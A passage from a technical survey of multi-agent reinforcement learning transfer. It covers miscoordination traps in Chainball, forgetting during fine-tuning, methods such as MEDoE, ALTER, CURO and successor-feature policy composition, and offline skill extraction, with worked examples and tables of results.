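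| Of these, equilibria if gains of up to 0.05 don't count | 10 (91%) | 21 (81%) |

More teams favoured an inferior joint action in the states near their own goal. In state 1, 90% of teams did, but the action was an equilibrium in only 7% of those cases. Good teams rarely fall back that far, so they had little practice there. Fosong and colleagues therefore concentrate on states 10 and 11.

They attribute this to miscoordinated exploration. Suppose the team reaches state 11, where the attackers have learned their half of the best joint action and the defenders have never played. If the attackers play correctly while the defenders choose at random, the team moves forward with an average probability of 0.28. If one attacker switches to a wrong action, the average is still about 0.25. Because the tables are random, one of that attacker's three wrong actions will look better than the right one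 almost half the time. The attacker then learns to abandon the correct action, the defenders adapt to the new one, and the team ends up with a joint action that no player can improve alone.

Researchers have also seen this pattern outside Chainball. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), independent learners that explore tend to converge on the equilibrium that is safer when others deviate, even if another one has a higher payoff. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that a proof of convergence near a stable equilibrium doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach.

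But untrained defenders can't be the whole explanation. They were just as untrained in states 8 and 9, where at most three of the 48 runs favoured an inferior joint action. In state 6, which neither drill covers, every run found the best joint action. Fosong and colleagues generated the tables once and used them in all runs, so states 10 and 11 may have contained worse traps. They don't report the same analysis for teams trained from scratch, so there is no evidence that the drills made teams more likely to fall into such traps.

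A wrong habit learned in a drill did little harm by itself. In states 5 and 7, the drills taught actions that the full game doesn't reward, yet 47 of the 48 runs ended with the best joint action in each. Only two players matter in those states, which leaves few ways to miscoordinate.

### Skills lost while waiting

The merged cooks in Overcooked get no reward until one of them passes the tomato and the other chops it. They didn't learn the pass in either drill, so they have to discover it by chance. Meanwhile, IPPO keeps updating their policies with an objective that includes an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. With no other reward to oppose it, the bonus pushes both cooks towards choosing all seven actions equally often.

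Small losses of precision matter a lot in a task with many steps. A cook who makes the right move 95% of the time completes a ten-step routine about 60% of the time. One who does so 50% of the time completes it about once in 1,000 attempts.

Fosong and colleagues checked for this kind of forgetting by periodically testing the cooks on their sub-tasks again during fine-tuning. The cooks' returns on these sub-tasks fell as training on the full game went on, so a cook that had learned to chop tomatoes might no longer be able to by the time one reached its chopping board.

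The same thing happens to single agents. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pull a bolt out of a wall and to push an object around a wall. They then gave it a longer task in which it had to hammer in a nail and push another object before using those two skills. While learning the new skills, the arm forgot the old ones. Its success rate at pushing around the wall fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and fine-tuning did no better overall than training from scratch.

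They attribute this to interference. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so learning to hammer changes the weights that pushing depends on, and nothing corrects the damage until the arm reaches the later stages again. A larger network didn't prevent forgetting, and a longer unfamiliar opening made it worse. Interference can't explain the Chainball results, because those players stored a separate set of numbers for each state.

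The best remedy on the robot task was to save situations from the earlier training, with the pretrained arm's actions in them, and rehearse them during fine-tuning. With rehearsal, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. Another method, kickstarting, keeps the agent close to its old behaviour in whatever situations it currently visits. It failed completely on this task because it also preserved the arm's useless behaviour in the opening stages, where the arm had never trained.

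### MEDoE

The method that Fosong and colleagues propose, MEDoE, short for Modulating Exploration and Training via Domain of Expertise, treats agents differently depending on whether they have practised the current situation. They call agent $i$ an expert at an observation $o_i$ if its policy there is close to that of some optimal joint policy $\pi^*$ for the full game:

$$\exists\, \pi^* \in \Pi^*_T:\quad D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot|o_i)\,\|\,\pi^*_i(\cdot|o_i)\big) < \tau,$$

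where $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and $\tau$ is a threshold. This is shared optimal behaviour defined for one agent in one situation. It doesn't require the agents to match the same optimal policy. If a game has two conventions, two agents could both qualify as experts and still fail together.

Nobody knows the optimal policies in advance, so MEDoE estimates expertise as follows:

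1. During the drills, it stores what each agent observed.
2. For each agent, it trains a small network to distinguish observations from that agent's own drill from observations in the other drill. In football, the position of the ball would be a good clue.
3. In the full game, the network's output $D_i$, between 0 and 1, serves as an estimate of the agent's expertise. An attacker near the opponents' goal gets a value close to 1.
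4. MEDoE uses $D_i$ to set three quantities that control how the agent explores and learns.

The first quantity is the temperature, which determines how random the agent's actions are: $T_i = T_{base}\,\beta_T^{1-D_i}$. The second is the weight of the entropy bonus, $\alpha_i = \alpha_{base}\,\beta_\alpha^{1-D_i}$, and the third is the weight of a penalty for departing from the policy learned in the drill, $\kappa_i = \kappa_{base}\,\beta_\kappa^{D_i}$. Fosong and colleagues set $\beta_T$ to 4 and the other two factors to 36 in all three games, which gives these values:

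| | Expert ($D_i = 1$) | Novice ($D_i = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 | 2 |
| Entropy bonus, relative to IPPO's usual value | 1/6 | 6 |
| Penalty for departing from the drill policy | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

Suppose a Chainball attacker would normally choose its favourite action 80% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and at a temperature of 2 only 54% of the time. At the lower temperature, two expert attackers therefore both play their favourite actions in 96% of steps. With attackers this consistent, a defender's right action moves the team forward with an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for a wrong action, even if the other defender is still choosing at random. That gap is nearly four times as large as the one the attackers faced when both defenders were choosing at random.

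The method works only if the drills cover enough of the full game that at least one agent is an expert in nearly every situation. The estimate also equates familiarity with expertise, which is wrong in a state such as 7, where the attack drill taught a different action from the one the full game needs.

MEDoE solved both Chainball and Overcooked in far fewer steps than any team trained from scratch, including the QMIX teams that had beaten plain fine-tuning in Overcooked. In football, it did no better than plain fine-tuning.

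Fosong and colleagues then tested every combination of the three controls, switching each on or off. In Chainball, all three contributed, and the temperature was important for reaching the highest returns, as the equilibrium explanation predicts. In Overcooked, the entropy bonus and the penalty were crucial, while the temperature made little consistent difference. In football, raising the temperature hurt performance. They suspect that a player who picks random directions from moment to moment makes little progress, whereas learning to run somewhere useful requires keeping to a new direction for many steps.

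They also tried plain fine-tuning with the penalty applied equally everywhere. It slowed forgetting and improved returns, but not as much as MEDoE, particularly in Overcooked. This fits what Wołczyk and colleagues found, because a uniform penalty works much like kickstarting and holds the cooks to their old habits even where those habits are useless. MEDoE relaxes the penalty in unfamiliar situations, but it can't rehearse situations the cooks don't reach. Their skill in the drills fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning and then recovered quickly, probably because the penalty starts to pull the cooks back towards a frozen copy of their old policies once the tomato gets through and familiar situations return.

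### One arm, then two

Forgetting is easier to avoid if the old policy can't change. *Residual Denoising Enables Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination on Demand* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adapts a robot arm that works alone so that it can work with a second arm. Its method, ALTER, uses imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy recorded demonstrations. The robots don't explore, so the miscoordinated exploration in Chainball can't arise here. The practical problem is that two-arm demonstrations are laborious to collect, because people have to operate both robots at once.

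The single-arm policy is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short sequence of movements remains. ALTER freezes this network and adds a smaller one, the coordination head, which corrects the result at each step:

$$D_{\phi} = D_{base} + \Delta_{\phi}.$$

Here $D_{base}$ is the frozen network's output and $\Delta_{\phi}$ is the correction. The correction starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly as before. The head learns from two-arm demonstrations which corrections reproduce the teamwork, and training penalizes any correction on recordings of the frozen policy working alone. Each arm runs its own copy with its own camera, and the arms don't communicate.

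In the main simulated task, one arm lifts a tray and sets it aside, the other wipes the dirt underneath, and the first puts the tray back. The single-arm policy could already move a tray and wipe. Dong and colleagues compared ALTER with a network of the same total size trained from scratch, and with fine-tuning the whole single-arm policy. The table gives the percentage success rate on the two-arm task, with the rate on the original single-arm tasks in brackets. The unadapted policy had a 97% success rate on the single-arm tasks.

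| Two-arm demonstrations | ALTER | Fine-tuning, both kinds of recordings | Fine-tuning, two-arm only | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.0 (97.0) | 33.0 (46.0) | 29.5 (20.0) | 13.5 (32.5) |
| 40 | 71.5 (97.5) | 59.5 (82.5) | 50.5 (34.0) | 28.0 (44.5) |
| 60 | 87.0 (97.0) | 63.5 (82.5) | 58.5 (25.0) | 59.0 (61.0) |

ALTER beat training from scratch by 21.5, 43.5 and 28 percentage points as the number of demonstrations increased. With 20 demonstrations, it led the better kind of fine-tuning by only two points, too little to mean much over 200 test episodes. The lead then grew to 12 points, and to 23.5 with 60 demonstrations. By then fine-tuning was hardly better than training from scratch, so most of the benefit of the single-arm training remained only when the old network stayed frozen.

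The comparison with training from scratch doesn't account for the data used to train the single-arm policy. That policy had learned from several hundred expert demonstrations, which the network trained from scratch never saw but might also have used. Dong and colleagues assume that robots often come with a trained policy but without its training data, in which case the comparison is fair.

Fine-tuning only on two-arm recordings badly damaged the robot's single-arm skills. It could no longer move a tray and put it back by itself, succeeding in 0% of attempts at all three budgets, although it did much the same thing with a partner. It may have learned to wait for the other arm to finish wiping before returning the tray, and so kept waiting when it worked alone.

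In trials with real robots, one arm took the lid off a box, the other put a plush bird inside, and the first replaced the lid. ALTER and fine-tuning with both kinds of recordings each succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 for training from scratch. However, the robot lost some of its old skills after fine-tuning. Working alone, the fine-tuned robot removed the lid in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 19 for ALTER.

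### What a part can teach

Another two-arm method makes it possible to state exactly what solo practice has to supply. Peters, Ferranti and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Diffusion*, use no two-arm demonstrations at all. They train each arm alone and combine the two policies with a cost $J$ that a person writes for the team, for example a penalty for collisions:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}|s) \propto e^{-J(s,\mathbf{a})/\lambda} \prod_i p_i(a_i|s_i),$$

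where $p_i$ is arm $i$'s own policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cost. If either arm's policy gives a movement zero probability, the product is zero and no cost function can bring the movement back. Solo training therefore has to include every movement the team will need, and the cost only selects among combinations of them.

In their experiment, two arms move a cube across a table too wide for either to do this alone. One puts the cube down in the middle, and the other picks it up. Half of the solo demonstrations show an arm picking up and placing cubes. The other half show it returning to its home position, which is pointless for an arm working alone but makes room for a partner. The researchers included this movement in the solo demonstrations because they knew the team would need it.

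How much agents still have to learn in the whole task depends on what their partners change. In *From Solo to Symphony* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a policy learned from solo demonstrations of moving to a landmark worked well in a team of three without correction. The team only had to learn who should go to which landmark. When agents picked landmarks at random, they kept choosing the same ones as each other, but a learned selector did about as well as a fixed assignment. But when two running robots were tied together with elastic tendons, the tendons and a change in the robots' mass altered how their bodies moved, and the solo policy couldn't control them until the team had learned corrections to its actions.

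Abboud and Gal (2026), in *MATES*, froze a policy that had learned to navigate alone and trained a small adapter that changes its input when other agents are nearby. They then measured the contribution of each separately. The frozen policy could do the task without the adapter, but it fell further behind as the team grew. They also put the adapter in front of a frozen network with random weights, the control that the ASALT experiments lacked. Agents using this version recovered some performance in some settings but never came close to the full method, so the gain came from the solo training and not just from the extra network.

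A drill can therefore teach actions whose value depends little on what the absent teammates do, such as chopping a tomato, gripping a tray or reaching a landmark. It can't teach the defenders' actions in state 11, which are good only in combination with the attackers' actions there. The same goes for choosing between landmarks and for waiting until the other arm has finished. An agent can also get in its teammates' way after completing its own part. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) addresses this by showing each agent the whole task along with its own share, and trying different divisions of the work during training instead of having a person fix one in advance.

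The position of the untaught step also matters. The Overcooked drills left out the first step, so the cooks could not use any of the skills they had practised until they learned it. If the drills had left out only the final serving, the cooks would have earned rewards for chopping and plating from the first game and kept practising both.

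## When the world stays the same and the reward changes

A football drill differs from a match in its players, starting positions and rewards, but two tasks can also differ in reward alone. The cooks keep the same kitchen, observations and actions, but tomato soup now earns a reward of 20, or a collision now brings a penalty of 5. Any source policy then runs in the target without padding or adapters, and everything the team has learned about how the kitchen works remains true, though the best way to behave may change.

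### A milder penalty as the source task

*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) creates the source task by changing the target task's reward. A team can't learn the target from scratch because it punishes failed teamwork, so the method first trains the team with a smaller punishment and then restores the full one.

The obstacle to avoid is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to avoid its part of the best joint action because that part scores badly, on average, with teammates who are still choosing roughly at random. Suppose two hunters stand on either side of an animal, and each can try to catch it, step left or step right. The team earns 10 if both try at once, loses 20 if only one tries, and otherwise gets 0. The table shows what the team earns for each action by one hunter, depending on what the other does.

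| This hunter | Other catches | Other steps left | Other steps right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 10 | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| Steps left | −20 | 0 | 0 | −6.7 |
| Steps right | −20 | 0 | 0 | −6.7 |

Stepping away loses less than trying to catch, so both hunters learn to step away, and the team gets 0 instead of 10. If the penalty were 5, catching would average 0 and stepping away −1.7, so both would learn to catch.

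Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, worked out when this happens. Let $r$ be the reward for a joint catch, $p$ the penalty for a lone attempt and $q$ the probability that the other hunter tries to catch. Leaving aside future rewards, stepping away looks better when

$$r < p\left(\frac{1}{q} - 2\right).$$

If the other hunter picks one of three actions at random, $q$ is 1/3 and the trap appears when the penalty exceeds the reward. If $q$ is above 1/2, the right side is negative, and no penalty can make catching look worse than stepping away.

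A milder source task can therefore help. Hunters who have learned to catch under a small penalty start the target task with $q$ close to 1, so each hunter's experience supports the right action. The same effect kept the copied team at AA in Target 2 of the A/B game after BB had become better, but here it keeps the team at a joint action that is still the best.

In this one-step game, catching together is optimal at every penalty, including zero, so the source optimum is also optimal in the target. In a longer hunt, it may not be. With no penalty, a hunter who tries to catch at every opportunity loses at most a little time, so an excellent source policy can include that habit, even though it leads to heavy penalties in the target. Waiting for a partner before trying to catch works well in both tasks, but the team has no reason to learn this in the source.

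Gupta and colleagues trained teams with several algorithms at a penalty of 0.004, with a reward of 1 for a catch, and then tested them at penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 without further training. Three standard algorithms that had solved the source task were ineffective in the target because their hunters hadn't learned to avoid failed attempts. The source and target shared an optimum, but these teams still needed practice in the target to find it.

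CURO provides that practice as follows:

1. Train a team on the target from scratch. It should fail, and its return serves as the benchmark.
2. Write a list of milder versions of the reward, starting with the smallest penalty.
3. Train a team on the mildest version until it stops improving.
4. Continue training that team on the target.
5. If its return is far above the benchmark, stop. Otherwise, train on the next version in the list, starting from what the team learned in the previous source task, and try the target again.

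In the hunting and StarCraft experiments, one source task with a penalty of zero was enough.

With QMIX, CURO transfers both the networks and the replay buffer, QMIX's store of past games. Shi and colleagues argue that copying the networks isn't enough, because early failures in the target task fill an empty buffer with penalties and quickly ruin a good initial policy. The transferred games contain many successful catches, and new games replace them only gradually. The transferred games also keep the source task's rewards, so the team at first trains partly on data in which failed attempts weren't penalized. The rate of random exploration doesn't go back up when the task changes, which should also help keep $q$ high.

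Shi and colleagues tested this on a hunt with eight hunters and eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, where a catch earned a reward of 10 and a lone attempt a penalty of 2. Plain QMIX never achieved a positive return, and QPLEX, a more flexible relative, also failed to solve the task. CURO solved it, and so did WQMIX, which gives extra weight to promising joint actions. They then required three hunters for each catch and used 16 hunters and 16 prey on a larger grid. Only CURO learned anything useful there, in a comparison that includes its training steps on source tasks.

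The StarCraft experiments with CURO use a modified SMAC reward that penalizes harm to allied units as much as it rewards harm to enemies. With this reward, QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on 8m, 8m_vs_9m, 3s_vs_5z or MMM2, a map with mixed armies. WQMIX learned a useful policy only on MMM2, while CURO won nearly every battle on all four maps.

But the win rate doesn't count allied losses, and QMIX already wins almost every battle on most SMAC maps when the penalty is zero. The source team could probably have won most of these battles before any training in the target. Casualties are more informative. On the three maps with death counts, the CURO team lost fewer units than a QMIX team trained without the penalty, and on 3s_vs_5z it took less damage. So the best way to fight had changed a little with the reward, and the team adjusted while keeping its ability to win.

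CURO also improved two algorithms that keep no replay buffer, HATRPO and HAPPO. In these tests, separate agents controlled different joints of a simulated robot, and the target task multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. CURO helped HATRPO by a wide margin on all four robots. It helped HAPPO on three of them and made no difference on the fourth.

Without the old games, CURO did worse on both hunts, and its results on two StarCraft maps were less stable. The method also needs an explicit penalty for miscoordination that a researcher can reduce. Chainball would have no such penalty, because its traps came from the probabilities of moving forward.

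*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) presents a different remedy that needs no source task. Its method makes agents' choices depend on one another while they act. It kept working in a game that punished coordination failures, where all the methods it was compared with fell to low success rates.

### Calculating the value of an old policy

CURO trains the team again for every new reward. If the rewards are combinations of the same ingredients, an agent can instead calculate how well an old policy would do under the new reward, without trying it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for single agents. They use the weighted-sum reward described earlier, $r = \phi^\top \mathbf{w}$, where the features $\phi$ describe what happened in a step and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ set its worth. The successor features of a policy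 $\pi$ are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}.$$

With the second equation, transfer takes little compute. The successor features depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the weights, so when only the weights change, one multiplication gives the old policy's value under the new weights.

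A single cook can serve onion or tomato soup. The features count the soups served of each kind, and the weights are the rewards per soup. The cook learned policy X when only onion soup earned a reward, and policy Y when only tomato soup did. Now each onion soup earns 1 and each tomato soup earns 2. The table gives the number of soups of each kind that the cook will still serve under each policy, without discounting.

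| Situation | Policy | Onion soups | Tomato soups | Value at the new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | X | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| | Y | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Tomatoes running low | X | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| | Y | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The cook should start with policy Y and switch to policy X when tomatoes run low. If the cook has served two onion and seven tomato soups by then, the day ends with seven of each, worth 21. That is more than either policy earns alone, and the cook earns it without practising at the new prices.

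Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement. In every state, the agent looks up the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) \in \operatorname{argmax}_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}.$$

If the estimated values are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, they prove that

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

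If the stored values are exact, the new policy is never worse than any stored policy in any state. The agent chooses each action as if it would follow the best stored policy afterwards. It can choose again at the next step, which can raise its expected return but not lower it. This argument assumes that the world still responds to actions as it did when the agent learned the stored values.

The guarantee doesn't need the source and target tasks to share any optimal behaviour, but it only compares the new policy with the stored ones. To bound the loss compared with the best possible policy, Barreto and colleagues need the target's weights to be close to those of some source task. That loss is at most

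$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{max} \min_j \|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j\| + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{max}$ is the largest size of the features. Like the earlier bounds on reward differences, this one can be pessimistic.

One test of successor features used a building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects on its way to a goal. The value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in total. Successor features more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a robot arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others it had never practised.

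Any reward fits the linear form if the reward itself counts as a feature, so the form is restrictive only because the old and new rewards must use the same features. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this requirement as a limitation, since features fixed in advance may leave out something important. It adds that successor features can't directly produce an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward.

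UneVEn applies successor features to the hunters' problem. The team trains at once on the target and on many nearby tasks with slightly different reward weights. During exploration, it often follows the policy for whichever task currently has the highest estimated value. This is usually one of the milder tasks, which the team solves first, so the hunters try to catch more often. That raises $q$ and makes the next, harsher task learnable.

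Gupta and colleagues tested UneVEn with eight hunters and three prey. It learned the hunt at every penalty they tried, up to 0.016, while QMIX failed at 0.008 and above. UneVEn teams trained at 0.004 also solved the hunts with penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 that the other teams had failed to solve. They attribute this to the agents learning the components of the reward, which lets them give the penalty more weight. Because they treat the team's value as the sum of the agents' values, each agent can recombine policies separately.

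### When each teammate recombines its own policies

In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zijian Zhao and Sen Li ask whether the single-agent guarantee still holds when each agent recombines policies separately. In their setting, every agent sees the whole state, and agent $i$ has its own features $\phi_i$ and weights $\mathbf{w}_i$. The team's return is the sum of the agents' returns. The team has stored $K$ joint policies from earlier tasks and can use them in two ways.

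In independent composition, each agent applies generalised policy improvement to its own part:

$$\pi_i(s) \in \operatorname{argmax}_{a_i} \max_k\, \psi_i^k(s,a_i)^\top \mathbf{w}_i.$$

Here $\psi_i^k$ predicts agent $i$'s features if it takes $a_i$ now while its teammates follow joint policy $k$, and all agents follow $k$ afterwards. In synchronised composition, the team finds the joint policy with the highest value in the current state, and each agent follows its part of that policy.

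Zhao and Li prove that independent composition keeps the guarantee if two requirements hold:

- **Selection alignment.** Agents choosing separately must arrive at a best joint action. This can fail when there are two equally good conventions, as it does for agents from separately trained teams.
- **Value validity.** The stored predictions must still be correct after all the agents have recombined. Each prediction assumes that teammates will follow a particular old policy, but they may be about to abandon it.

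Value validity can fail even if every agent's reward depends only on its own action. Zhao and Li prove this with a two-agent, two-round game. The agents play round 2 in one room if they chose the same action in round 1, and in another room if they chose different actions. The table gives the rewards at the target's weights.

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
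|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Round 2, after the same action | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Round 2, after different actions | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the better of two stored joint policies, agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B in round 1, and both play A in round 2. The total reward is 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

Now each agent recombines. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will still play B, which makes A worth 33 + 101 = 134 and B worth 48 + 36 = 84, so agent 1 keeps A. Agent 2 assumes that agent 1 will still play A, which makes A worth 56 + 119 = 175 and B worth 94 + 59 = 153, so agent 2 switches to A.

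Both agents have now played A, which takes them to the room for matching actions. Agent 1 expected a reward of 101 in the other room, but the best it can get here is 60. The team earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268, which is 19 less than the stored policy earns. Agent 2 got the 175 it expected, but its switch lowered agent 1's reward by more than it raised its own.

Zhao and Li describe such a result as worse than every stored policy, but the inequality they prove compares it only with the best one. In their example, a second stored policy is worth 213, so 268 lies between the two. However, the weaker policy doesn't affect either agent's choice, so if we delete it, the agents still end up with 268, which is now worse than their only stored policy. The failure can therefore happen even with a single old policy, when two agents try to improve on it at the same time.

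A central planner that applies generalised policy improvement to whole joint actions finds the best possible result in this game, 321. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, so the method is practical only for a few agents.

Synchronised composition achieves the 287. It is safe because the agents always follow the same stored joint policy, so each agent's teammates behave as the prediction assumes. If the team later changes to another joint policy, all the agents switch together, so the single-agent argument still applies with the team treated as one agent.

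The drawback is that in any state the team can choose from only $K$ joint actions. If each stored policy pursues one goal that the whole team shares, none will send agent 1 to one place and agent 2 to another. The agents must also all pick the same policy, which is easy when they see the same state, but in a Dec-POMDP they would need a shared signal.

Independent composition is safe in a narrower class of tasks, where each agent's movements depend only on its own actions and its features don't involve its teammates. Value validity then holds automatically. Cooks who never get in each other's way and each have their own pot would meet these conditions, but cooks who pass tomatoes across a counter would not.

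### Two agents on a grid

Zhao and Li tested both rules on a 5-by-5 grid, where two agents move for 40 steps and earn rewards for occupying valuable cells. A coupling parameter $\kappa$ controls how much the agents affect each other. When both head for the same cell, $\kappa$ is the probability that only one gets through. The other is blocked, which carries a 2-point penalty. At $\kappa = 0$, both can enter, so neither agent's movement depends on the other.

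In one set of tasks the two agents' valuable regions are in different places, and in the other the same region is valuable to both. The team has four stored joint policies, each specialised for a different goal. The table shows average team returns. MA-USFA is Zhao and Li's method, and the last column gives the returns of a team retrained from scratch for each task.

| Goals | $\kappa$ | Synchronised | Independent | MA-USFA | Retrained |
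|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 0 | 23.42 | 38.73 | 38.40 | 38.69 |
| Distinct | 1 | 23.44 | 38.31 | 38.25 | 38.48 |
| Overlapping | 0 | 31.52 | 38.77 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| Overlapping | 0.25 | 31.36 | 29.96 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| Overlapping | 0.5 | 31.27 | 21.04 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| Overlapping | 1 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

When the agents have distinct goals, they never collide, so coupling makes no difference. Independent composition sends each agent to its own region and scores about 38, as good as retraining. Synchronised composition must use one shared goal for both agents and scores about 23.

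With overlapping goals, independent composition is still best when the agents can share a cell. As $\kappa$ rises, the agents keep heading for the same place and block each other more often. At full coupling, independent composition scores 7.07 and synchronised composition 31.24. The gap widens in larger teams. With five agents at full coupling, independent composition scores −37 and synchronised composition 47.

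The cause here is different from the one in the two-round example, so this result does not directly confirm that example. Zhao and Li deliberately left the collision penalty out of the features, so no stored prediction includes it. At full coupling, the reported collision rate is 0.369. If that is the number of collisions per step, the penalties over 40 steps total about 29.5 points, almost the whole drop from 38.77 to 7.07. The same calculation roughly matches the drops at the other values of $\kappa$. The agents seem to score lower mainly because their predictions omit part of the reward, not because their teammates have changed.

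Synchronised composition can have the same problem. When Zhao and Li added a policy that sends both agents to the contested region, synchronised composition chose it at full coupling and its performance fell to 7.08, although the four original policies were still available. The predictions for the new policy were too high because they left out its collisions. The safety proof for synchronised composition assumes correct predictions, so a team can rely on it only if its features include every important part of the reward.

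### Learning how to combine the policies

MA-USFA extends *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018), a single-agent method that trains one network on many rewards so that it can estimate successor features for goals it hasn't practised. Zhao and Li give each agent such a network and add the teammates' weights to its input. An agent's predictions then depend on what its teammates are trying to do, rather than on one fixed set of old policies.

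A second network, the composer, takes the state and all the agents' predicted values as input and chooses a stored policy for each agent. It initially makes the same choices as independent composition. Zhao and Li then train it on the rewards the team actually receives, keeping the prediction networks frozen, so it can learn about collisions, which the predictions leave out. After this training, the team handles a new goal without further learning.

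On the grid, MA-USFA came close to the better of the two fixed rules at every setting in the table. Zhao and Li expect, but don't prove, that it will always do at least as well as independent composition, because training starts from that rule and aims only to raise the team's return. In a second set of results for the same four policies, with overlapping goals and $\kappa = 0.5$, MA-USFA scored 28.34 instead of 30.94, three points below synchronised composition. The margins of error come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

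Retraining isn't an upper limit either, because other methods beat it in several rows. Each retrained team trained for 4,000 episodes on its one task. MA-USFA used 8,000 episodes for the predictions and 1,000 for the composer, so it needs fewer episodes than retraining if the team will face at least three different goals.

The larger experiment controls traffic lights at 196 intersections in a 28-by-7 section of Manhattan, with one agent at each. The features are queue length, waiting time, pressure (a measure of congestion) and speed. All intersections share the same weights in one version, while each has its own in the other. The agents in this experiment are coupled through the road network, because traffic that backs up at one intersection affects its neighbours.

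| Weights | Method | Return | Completed trips | Waiting time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| | Independent | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| | MA-USFA | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Separate | Synchronised | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| | Independent | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| | MA-USFA | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

MA-USFA's return was about 8% higher than the better fixed rule's in both versions, and about 40% more trips finished under its traffic lights. Average travel time was longer with shared weights, which Zhao and Li attribute to more long trips finishing. The composer was trained for 200 episodes for this network, while the fixed rules don't learn how to combine policies. Zhao and Li report no retrained teams for traffic, so the results don't show how close MA-USFA comes to teams that learn each task from scratch.

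The two fixed rules hardly differed, although intersections strongly affect one another. A smaller policy library did better than either rule. With only one stored policy, synchronised composition runs that policy all the time, and this returned 2032 with shared weights. With five stored policies, it returned 1993. If the predictions had been exact, adding policies couldn't have lowered the return, so prediction errors must have lowered it by more than the extra policies raised it.

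Successor features can also support transfer between games with opponents. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* applies them to a chase on a small grid, where a robber and a police officer take turns moving and the exit changes between tasks. Each player assumes the other will reply as harmfully as possible. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because the proof compares the new policy with the worst stored one instead of the best.

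After practicing with one exit, the players were given a new one and no further training. The researchers then measured how far the players' estimates of the game's value were from those of a standard learner after 2,000 games. When the new exit was one cell from the old one, the error was 0.07, compared with 0.54 for untrained players. At four cells it was 0.14, compared with 0.90, and at five cells it was 0.62, compared with 0.87. Practice helped much less at the greatest distance, even though the rules and the features stayed the same.

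## Skills extracted from recordings of several tasks

Nearly every team described so far learned by playing, and most could also practise in the target task. A company that wants to coordinate warehouse robots may have no accurate simulator and may not want untrained robots to experiment, but it may have logs of past operations. Offline multi-task learning tries to learn from such logs alone. The agents train on a fixed set of recorded games from a few source tasks, without acting themselves, and then play unseen tasks with no further practice.

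Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated return, but when it learns only from recordings, an action that nobody took in them can have a high estimate purely by mistake. An agent that can play soon discovers the mistake by trying the action, but an offline agent never does. The problem is worse for teams because they have so many joint actions. In 5m_vs_6m, five marines with 12 actions each have 248,832 joint actions, and a few thousand recorded battles cover very few of them in any given state.

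A policy that handles this problem can still transfer badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few is More*, trained an advanced offline algorithm on recordings of a task with ten agents. The resulting policy performed poorly on tasks with fewer agents, although those tasks look easier. They concluded that agents should extract skills (reusable patterns of behaviour, such as retreating when badly hurt) from the recordings and select a suitable one in each new situation.

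### Shared skills, different choices

This approach needs less than shared optimal behaviour. It assumes that the tasks share a set of skills and differ only in which skill is best when. One way to write this is

$$\pi^*_m(a \mid h) = \sum_{z \in Z} \sigma_m(z \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, z),$$

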